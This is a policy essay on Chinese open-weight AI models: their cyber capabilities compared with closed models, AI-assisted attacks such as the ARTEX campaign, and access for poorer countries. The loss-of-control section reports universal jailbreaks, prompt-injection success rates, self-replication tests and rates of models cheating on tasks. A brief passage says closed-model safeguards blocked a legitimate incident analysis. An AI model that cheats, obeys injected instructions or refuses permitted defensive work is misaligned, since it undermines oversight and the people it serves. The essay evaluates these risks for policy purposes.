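SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model trailed two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months in cyber and biology tests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful uses). Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it, which leaves its cyber comparison with GLM-5.2 incomplete.

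A model that never refuses may still give a terrorist little help. Legitimate researchers also ask dual-use questions, and an answer may be wrong or no better than a textbook. A stronger test would compare how far novices using GLM-5.2 and novices using ordinary search tools got with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. The Next Web mentions no such trial and does not give the number of tasks.

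Closed models are also less secure than the comparison with Opus 4.7 suggests. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks" in Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These prompts get past a model's refusals on many subjects, though the developers can still fix the models.

Developers could have supplied some of the missing evidence themselves. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices they propose for open weights, and most met none.

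### How far open models trail on cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled code does. The easiest suit a technically minded beginner, and the eight hardest normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

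The longer figure comes from "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on its own. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got on average as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and wasn't among the leading models for cyberattacks even when it came out. On long attacks, then, V4-Pro, the second-best open model, is further behind the leading models than GLM-5.2, the best one.

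AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. A model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan. The ranges also have no defenders who respond and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a success there is weaker evidence of hacking ability than a break-in at a well-run company. Refusals hardly affected the results, but AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

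The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2. CAISI judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which is also a lag of four months. The model's general capabilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore seems nearer the frontier in hacking than it is overall, so a general ranking would understate the risk.

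The two governments' institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot AI published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies partly on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The most serious outcome is an attack that can run any code the attacker chooses. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it on 20 on average.

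K3 came closer on the simulated network, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Four closed models that were already publicly available had also completed the attack, the best in seven of ten runs.

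UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. They had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores don't show what an ordinary customer would get. An attacker choosing between the products on sale could find a much smaller gap than 32% against 76%, because the stronger model might refuse.

### What a few months buys defenders

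Suppose a closed model released in April can find a kind of software flaw that no earlier model could. If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, one with the same ability will become available for anyone to download sometime between August and November. With the longer gap of 2025, it would have arrived between October and the following February.

A bank with access to the closed model could use those months to search its own code, fix the flaws it finds and install other companies' updates. It could also replace old passwords and keys, and practise shutting off part of its network. Four months is probably enough for internet-facing systems, but replacing an old central database could easily take longer than seven. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to put basic protections in place and to use AI in their defence.

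The calculation leaves out several things that could make the real window shorter or less useful:

- The closed model's developer may give access to only some defenders at first, and a small hospital is unlikely to be among them.
- Criminals can get round a closed model's safeguards, so some harm may start in April.
- Once an open model is out, other people can train it further and improve its skills.
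- A software company's repair protects nobody until customers install it.

Attackers can also move much faster than a lag of months suggests. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, looked at attacks in the first half of 2026 on flaws with published, working attack code. It found that 88% of the attacks it observed came within 48 hours of the code's publication. AISI's delay instead concerns how long the skill of finding and exploiting flaws takes to spread. A defender who spends four months fixing known problems can still have only two days to respond when a new one appears.

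The April example is close to a real case. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, and K3 had not repeated them by July. In mid-August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. If Z.AI was right, the early end of the window was about accurate, though a developer's own assessment is weaker evidence than an outside test.

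The window can also lengthen if companies withhold some weights or reduce their models' hacking skills, as Chinese companies had begun to do by late 2026. A gap measured in July cannot reflect those decisions.

### Attacks that used open models

In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). By October, security companies were describing AI-accelerated attacks.

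The largest case involved Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike's name for an espionage group linked to China. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group began using a program called ARTEX on 17 October. ARTEX lets a language model plan an attack and divide the work among several AI agents. In 11 days the group used it against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence companies. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

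The number of successful attacks is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations after break-ins, but it told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger number includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. A CrowdStrike executive said that ARTEX could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person at a keyboard could issue up to 40. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason to prefer its confirmed figures.

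This case is good evidence that attackers find a Chinese open-weight model useful, but weaker evidence that publishing the weights made the attacks possible. It is unclear from the accounts whether Vapor Panda ran its own copy or paid for a hosted service. If it used DeepSeek's own service, it could have done the same with closed weights, and DeepSeek could have blocked it. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* adds that ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the framework's documentation. People still directed the attacks, and many of the techniques were familiar.

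A smaller case may be more relevant to open weights. The security company Kaspersky described Chinese-speaking attackers who broke into educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries. They took over the accounts that control a whole network three to four days after installing their agent. Help Net Security writes that the language model ran on the attackers' own server. If that is true, they had the weights and no provider could have noticed them. But the article does not name the model, and the server may only have passed requests to an outside service.

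ARTEX shows how little a recall can achieve. iTnews reports that its developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies and a paid edition continued to circulate. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks using AI agents in September and 126 in October by the time of its report. These totals do not separate open models from closed ones, and better detection could explain part of the rise.

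Reports of misuse also tend to miss the cases that worry critics most. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and banned their accounts. If those people had run an open-weight model privately, its developer would have had no logs to check. The lack of a known biological case involving open weights is therefore only mildly reassuring, and counting reported cases will make closed models look more dangerous relative to open ones than they are.

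### Defenders use them too

Hugging Face turned to open models in July 2026 after the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked its attempts to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The safeguards apparently misclassified the analysis as an attack. SaferAI counted GLM-5.2's lack of refusals against it, but this also let Hugging Face use the model to investigate the break-in.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 to be on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. Some of the signatories sell chips or computing power to people who run open-weight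 models.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replied that defenders move more slowly than attackers. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, he said, but a hospital cannot. His argument is convincing for a hospital with old equipment and few specialists, but less so for Hugging Face, which could use a downloaded model during the attack itself.

Defenders could get much of this benefit without published weights if closed developers gave them versions that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register for their models with the strongest hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news article on Z.AI's release. Registration works for a large bank that plans ahead, but a company that has just discovered a break-in may not be able to wait for approval, and one in a country that the provider doesn't serve may never get it. If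 companies withheld the strongest weights, the loss to defenders would depend largely on how well these registration programmes work.

### Do attackers have enough computing power?

The Zhipu engineer who spoke to Cheung and Wang argued that few people could run the most advanced models at a scale that threatens national security. A model's size does limit who can run it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 2,800 gigabytes, while a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,130 gigabytes of fast memory. Running K3 at that precision would therefore require at least three such servers. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, would fit on one.

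However, attackers do not need their own servers. Because the weights are public, cloud companies from Amazon to smaller specialists can offer the same model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that competition among them pushes prices towards the cost of computing, which AISI's estimates show can be low. Vapor Panda's planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens in one intrusion, 14 times the limit for one of AISI's test runs.

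| Model | AISI's estimate for 100 million tokens | Same rate for 1.4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $1,190 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $644 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $17 |

The last column is a rough guide, since providers charge different rates for input and output and the mix in a real attack may differ from AISI's. It also leaves out the other agents' work. But even if an intrusion with V4-Pro cost ten times as much as the table shows, it would be less than $200, which almost any criminal could afford. At the table's rates, two hundred intrusions would cost about $3,400 with V4-Pro and $238,000 with Opus 4.6.

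Some attackers don't pay for the AI they use. SiliconANGLE describes a May 2026 campaign in which an intruder took over a company's cloud account, unlocked its access to AI models and sent nearly 200,000 requests. Attackers can use stolen access to run closed models too, so it weakens the argument about computing power but doesn't strengthen the case against open weights.

Critics also have less reason to fear an open model on rented servers than a private copy, because the hosting company can supervise its customers if it chooses to. An attacker who wants to avoid all supervision needs hardware, money and some skill, and must spend more to attack many targets at once. The engineer's argument therefore holds for the largest models run in secret at great scale, but it fails for smaller models and for attacks where one success is enough.

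### The thinner evidence on loss of control

Tests relevant to loss of control mostly measure tendencies or skills that might contribute to it. Concordia AI's platform, for example, treats dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Such a model may still do nothing worse than give wrong answers. On the honesty test in the platform's first report, only four models scored above 80 points and 30% scored below 50.

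AISI has tested the skills a model would need to copy itself to other machines. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves elsewhere and keep their access. AISI points out that even a perfect score would not show that a model could really copy itself, or that it would try without instructions. These results are also a year older than K3, which is a long time given how quickly AISI has found models improving at cyberattacks.

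The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done similar work in China. Its 2025 assessment covered deception, self-replication and collusion between models, and found that no recent frontier model crossed its red lines, the points at which it would want development or deployment to stop. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the analysis in February 2026 to account for more capable models and the spread of AI agents. The red lines apply to open and closed models alike, so crossing one would not show that publishing a model's weights had made it dangerous.

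Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has published a tracker that compares how often more recent models cheat to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.AI and Moonshot were among the worst. But two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 50.9% and 62.8% of cases, so closed weights don't guarantee good behaviour.

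Gray Swan also tested whether instructions hidden in a document or web page could take over a model. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This is a serious weakness in an agent that handles a company's email, but such an attack is closer to misuse than to loss of control because the agent is obeying an outsider.

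None of these tests compares the same model under open and closed release. They can show that today's open models behave worse on average, but that may be because their developers spend less on safety training. Open release itself would matter more if a model spread to machines whose owners could not or would not shut it down, but there is no good evidence of that so far.

### Findings that would change the argument

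A series of attacks by people who had lost their accounts with closed providers and switched to downloaded weights would seriously weaken the case for open release. Investigators could look for such cases in the records of seized servers. Even stronger evidence would be a controlled trial in which novices with an open model did far better at a stand-in for weapons work than novices with search engines and closed models with safeguards, because it would measure the added danger almost directly.

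The critics' case would be weaker if investigators found that attackers mostly used hosted services and switched easily between open and closed models. It would also be weaker if models trained without dangerous data remained poor at dangerous tasks after months of hostile retraining, or if organisations that used open models repaired their systems much faster than those that didn't. Evidence that open models were falling further behind closed ones would help supporters less than it seems to, because it could mean that companies had stopped publishing their best models.

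To test whether publishing weights makes loss of control more likely, researchers could compare how often an open model resists being shut down in its original form, after users have modified it, and on the developer's hosted service. If the modified versions resisted far more often, that would be a specific reason to withhold weights. If all three behaved alike, Concordia AI and Z.AI would have better grounds for leaving loss of control off their list of dangers that openness makes worse.

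Webster asks what events might make Chinese officials less willing to accept the release of future models. The attacks reported in October hit foreign ministries and American companies. A comparable attack on Chinese hospitals or banks, carried out with a Chinese model, would probably influence officials in Beijing more than any benchmark.

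## Do open weights give poorer countries lasting access?

With public weights, a health ministry in a poor country can keep a model that no foreign supplier can switch off. To benefit from it for years, the ministry also needs a licence that permits its planned uses, computers that can run the model, good answers in its patients' languages, and newer models when this one becomes outdated. Publishing the weights largely meets the need for a licence, but the country must still find most of the money and skill for the rest.

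### Permission to use

Chinese licences became much freer in 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba had limited two sizes of its 2024 Qwen 2.5 family to research, and that DeepSeek's V3 came out that December with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Of their stronger successors, Qwen3 was released under the Apache 2.0 licence and R1 under the MIT licence. Apache 2.0's copyright licence is expressly perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT licence lacks that wording but has no end date.

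Later models may come with stricter terms. According to Sharma, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company. This clause would probably not affect a university in Nairobi that runs K3 for its own staff, but a telecom company that wanted to sell K3 across East Africa might need Moonshot's consent. Most people in the region would have to rely on a company like that to use such a large model.

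A licence from the developer also leaves some legal questions open. *China's Open-source Large AI Models and the Global Digital Divide*, a 2026 article in a Xihua University journal, is mostly favourable to Chinese models. It argues that their low cost narrows gaps in access, that their permissive licences narrow gaps in use, and that they also narrow gaps in digital skills. But it warns that intellectual property law and open-source licences can conflict. For example, a developer can pass on only the rights it has, so an MIT licence would not entitle a publisher in Lagos to print a passage that the model had memorised from someone else's novel. The article proposes faster legislation and closer international cooperation, but both take years, and small companies have to decide now whether to risk a lawsuit.

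### The memory a model needs

A computer can run a large model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in fast memory. Developers can shrink them by quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely and usually costs some quality. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up:

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

A common type of accelerator, a chip designed for AI calculations, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3's 1,400 gigabytes require at least 18 of these chips. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and this grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Such chips usually come eight to a server, so in practice a buyer would need three servers.

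| Model | Parameters | Memory at four bits | Minimum number of 80 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1, or an ordinary laptop |
| Largest Qwen3 | 235 billion | 118 GB | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 160 GB | 2, with no working memory left |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

The claim of equal access is therefore fair for small models. A rural clinic can run an eight-billion-parameter model on a laptop without an internet connection, using the same file as a clinic in Shanghai. For K3, the claim is true of the licence but misleading in practice, because few public bodies in poor countries have three such servers, steady electricity and cooling, and engineers to maintain them.

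Changing a model takes more memory than running it. By a common rule of thumb, retraining a whole model takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer must store corrections and running averages as well as the weights. That comes to 128 gigabytes for the small model and 44,800 gigabytes for K3, which would require 560 accelerators. Some methods use less memory by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, but the machine must still hold the whole model. The freedom to modify K3 is therefore much less useful to a laboratory in Dhaka than the freedom to modify a small Qwen model.

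*Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, defends open release by arguing that DeepSeek keeps its advantage after publishing its weights, because deploying a frontier model well is difficult and running it very cheaply is harder still. This argument makes commercial sense, but it weakens the diplomatic claim that open weights give poorer countries lasting access. If rival technology companies struggle to run DeepSeek's models as cheaply as DeepSeek does, a ministry with a small budget will struggle more.

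### Renting the model instead

Most organisations that want a very large model would do better to rent it. Suppose a ministry bought 24 accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each. The chips would cost $720,000, or $180,000 a year over four years, before electricity and staff. The British institute AISI estimated that 100 million tokens from GLM-5.2 cost $46. Even at ten times that rate, $180,000 would buy about 39 billion tokens a year, enough for more than 21,000 questions a day at 5,000 tokens each. A ministry that asked fewer questions would save money by renting.

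Renting an open-weight model is safer for a ministry than renting a closed one, because several companies can host the same weights. If one company raises its prices or closes the ministry's account, the ministry can move to another and keep the same model, instructions and tests.

But relying on a hosted model brings back some of the dependence that open weights are supposed to remove. Sharma writes that African projects to build "sovereign" AI rely heavily on American clouds and grants. She also reports that the Trump administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Under such an order, a Ghanaian project that used Qwen on an American cloud could lose its service because of a dispute between Washington and Beijing. The project could still download the weights, but it would have to find another host quickly.

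Renting can also send data abroad, and the Xihua article's warning about data sovereignty matters most in that case. Hospital records sent to a foreign host may fall under two countries' laws, a conflict that keeping them on a local machine avoids. The article recommends grading data, with different rules for each grade, and using regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a service under supervision before general rules apply. Under graded rules, a hospital might send general medical questions to a large hosted model and process patient records on a small one in its own building. It would get much of the benefit of both if the small model was good enough in the local language.

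### Local languages and needs

A model learns a language mainly from the text in its training data, and many African and Asian languages have little text online. Poor coverage also raises the cost of using a model, because models split text into pieces called tokens and tend to use more of them for words in languages that are rare in the training data. To take an invented example, if a sentence took 10 tokens in English and 25 in Amharic, an Ethiopian user would pay two and a half times as much to process it and could fit less text into each request.

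Open weights let local developers fill some of these gaps. For example, Homeland Security News Wire reports that the developers of Singapore's Sea-Lion (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) built a recent version on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's wealthy government paid for work that could also help speakers of Khmer or Burmese in poorer countries, and that Alibaba might never have found profitable.

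The choice of Qwen shows that Sea-Lion's developers considered it a good starting point, but not how well the finished model answers a farmer's question in Khmer. Testing that would require local speakers to write realistic questions and judge the answers, since a test translated from English may leave out local crops, laws or medicines. Such tests are particularly important for small models, which have less capacity for many languages. The model a clinic can afford to run may well be the one that performs worst in the local language.

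Developers could also help by disclosing what they trained on. *Beyond Transparency Theatre* (2025), a policy brief for the G20 by Samuel and Chhavi Banswal, a researcher in New Delhi, welcomes DeepSeek's open weights but asks developers to meet the Open Source Initiative's full definition. That would mean also publishing the training code and describing where the data came from. Few poor countries could afford to repeat the training of a frontier model, so the code would be of limited use to them. A description of the data would be useful immediately, because a team in Kampala could check whether it included much Luganda before they spent months on fine-tuning.

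### What adoption figures show

Chinese models have spread widely among developers. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, and Chinese models were the basis for 63% of the new derivative models published there, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Neither figure measures how much the models are used or where their users live. A company's automated tests may download the same files hundreds of times, while one download to a national server may serve a million people. A derivative may be a popular medical assistant or an unused compressed copy.

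Some of the best-documented adopters are in rich countries. In Japan, Rakuten's model uses DeepSeek V3, and the government's Geniac programme helped pay for a model that the laboratory Abeja built on Qwen. Singapore's Sea-Lion also builds on Chinese weights. These projects show that well-funded teams with good engineers find such weights useful, but a ministry without such a team might get much less from them.

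The claims about poorer countries are broader and less well supported. Cheung and Wang write that uptake across Africa and Latin America has been quick, citing RAND and *MIT Technology Review*, but they give no usage figures. The companies Yu named in *Science and Technology Daily*, such as Ruangguru in Indonesia and Yotta in India, are examples of adoption, but a company's announcement does not show how many customers use the model or whether they still use it a year later.

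Sharma reports that in 2025 Malaysia's government announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. DeepSeek's licence allowed the project, but Malaysia also had to consider how the United States would react. Sharma attributes to countries like Malaysia the view that Chinese open models are "something you can control". The episode suggests that these countries have more control over the weights than over the chips that run them.

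Surveys of hospitals, schools and small companies a year after they installed a model would be much better evidence of lasting access than download counts. The surveys could cover how many people used the model each week, in which language, on whose servers, and what it replaced. Records from local cloud companies could also help, although they would not include people who run small models on their own laptops.

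### When the next release does not come

Even Sharma, who otherwise criticizes China's strategy, accepts that users can keep a downloaded model forever. She thinks countries become dependent because of "the next release they don't have".

How long an open model stays useful depends on the task. A model that sorts letters well at a land registry in 2026 will sort similar letters just as well in 2030. But a model that a bank uses to find flaws in its software loses value as soon as attackers get a better one. A model's advice on taxes or medicines also goes out of date, though users can partly fix this by giving the model current documents. A poor country with many tasks like letter sorting could benefit from a single good release for years.

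China's reasons for releasing open models could weaken as its companies catch up and have more to protect. As signs of this, He cites the forced cancellation of Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up, and reported efforts to keep AI specialists from leaving China. The draft export rules of October 2026, which would grant open releases an automatic licence, would also give Beijing a way to stop new ones.

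Sharma's comparison with telecommunications rests partly on Ethiopia. In 2006 ZTE, a Chinese equipment maker, offered the country $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network, without requiring it to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions rose more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia awarded the work without competition and lost so much bargaining power that it later split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Still, the deal was not simply a mistake, because it gave Ethiopians a network that no Western lender would finance.

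Replacing a model is much easier than replacing a network. The United States has approved $4.98 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, and the work was still unfinished after six years. Sharma herself says moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is not yet dependent. Developers in Southeast Asia already protect themselves by building regional models on both American and Chinese ones.

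This protection lasts only if users keep what they need to switch models. Suppose a justice ministry has fine-tuned Qwen on 50,000 court documents. If it saved the documents and a set of test questions, it can fine-tune another base model and compare the results. If a contractor kept the documents and handed over only the finished model, the ministry can run that model indefinitely but can't easily replace it. Governments that want lasting access should insist on owning the training examples and tests as well as the weights.

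### "Using technology to carry rules"

Zhang Huibin, the law professor who wrote about open weights with Xu Lei, sees influence over standards as an advantage for China. In the June 2026 article, which Cheung and Wang quote, he describes strong open-weight models as a "digital public good" and expects that countries using them will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. He considers this more sustainable and persuasive than exporting rules on their own. A country deciding whether to adopt a Chinese model has good reason to take this argument seriously.

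Technical standards can spread with a model in this way. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model that used an unfamiliar data format, which the company said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out in spring 2026. A country that builds its public services around DeepSeek will find Chinese chips easier to adopt, and engineers who learn on Chinese systems may prefer to stay with them. Huawei has promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. American companies run similar programmes, as Sharma acknowledges.

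Governance norms spread less easily. China's rules on safety assessments and on labelling AI-generated content are not in the weights, and Ghana's parliament could set different rules for a service that uses Qwen. But some norms are built into a model's behaviour, because a developer that must satisfy Chinese rules on politically sensitive content may train the model to avoid certain subjects. A user with the weights can test for this and try to train it away, unlike someone who can only use the model through the developer's app.

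Zhang assumes too much in saying that countries would "naturally" adopt Chinese rules. A country is more likely to adopt them if it also buys Chinese cloud services and chips, sends its officials to Chinese training courses, and has no rules of its own. Publishing the weights makes a country more likely to buy the cloud services and chips, but doesn't compel any of these choices. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, but Zhang expects influence to come from users' habits and the systems around the model, which can last even if China never threatens to take anything away.

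The Xihua article treats power over AI rules as a problem for both China and its partners. It warns that AI governance is becoming fragmented and politicised, and recommends a limited alignment of national and international rules. Its approach is more cautious than Zhang's because it leaves countries room to differ. Someone would still have to decide which rules to align, and China has created an organisation where governments could do that.

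### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters there. The signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Business Times' *Waico* reports that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed. Eight more countries, including Togo, Tanzania, Sudan and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, the broadcaster CCTV reported. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

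Three countries must ratify the agreement, not just sign it, before the organisation exists, according to Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean who has analysed the agreement article by article. Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) that China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, and the Russian government accepted it later that month. The Russian news site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree. Unless a third country had ratified by then, 26 November is safer to read as the date of the decree.

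According to Magliveras, WAICO's aims under Article 2 include making AI technologies and services more accessible. Under Article 3, the organisation is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help members build capacity, align technical standards and governance rules, and encourage joint work on an open-source ecosystem, all for civilian purposes. A ministry in Tanzania, for instance, might use it to find a Brazilian team with a model that recognises crop diseases.

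None of the functions he describes obliges a member to publish a model, sets licence terms, or guarantees that a model will have a successor or that any country will get a given amount of computing power. He finds no explicit commitment to open-source models in the announcement of WAICO, the chair's statement or Xi's speech, although Xi encouraged open source in general terms. The term "open-source ecosystem" could mean anything from the largest models to a shared library of small programs.

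The specific promises so far come from China, but accounts of them differ. By one account, Xi pledged 5,000 training opportunities for developing countries, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* describes funding for 5,000 AI research projects. Training would help with the shortage of engineers, and research projects might produce models for local needs. Under either version, a country that wanted to run Kimi K3 would still have to obtain 18 accelerators.

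Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The organisation may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if its council approves and the gift does not distort its purposes. This could fund shared data centres. It could also let a model developer or cloud company pay for projects that use its own products, especially if the council applies the condition on distortion loosely.

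Members want different things from WAICO, and not every founder sees itself as a recipient of Chinese models. Kazakhstan's government hoped to narrow its technology gap and learn from other countries, according to the legal news site Zakon.kz. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told Interfax that membership would also help promote Russian products in foreign markets.

WAICO's work on standards could reduce poorer countries' dependence or increase it. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists technical standards and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together) ahead of open source among WAICO's main functions. If members agreed on formats that let users move easily between Chinese, American and Indian models, poorer countries would gain bargaining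 power. If members adopted the formats of China's leading companies, poorer countries would become more dependent, and WAICO would have the effect Zhang hopes open weights will have.

China cannot formally impose that choice. The council decides by consensus where it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 38 signatories joined, a quorum would be 26 members, and 18 votes could then carry a decision. Poorer members would have enough votes to ask for shared computing centres, mirror copies of published weights in several countries, or notice before a developer changes its licence. They would still need someone to pay for the computing centres, and China is the most likely to offer.
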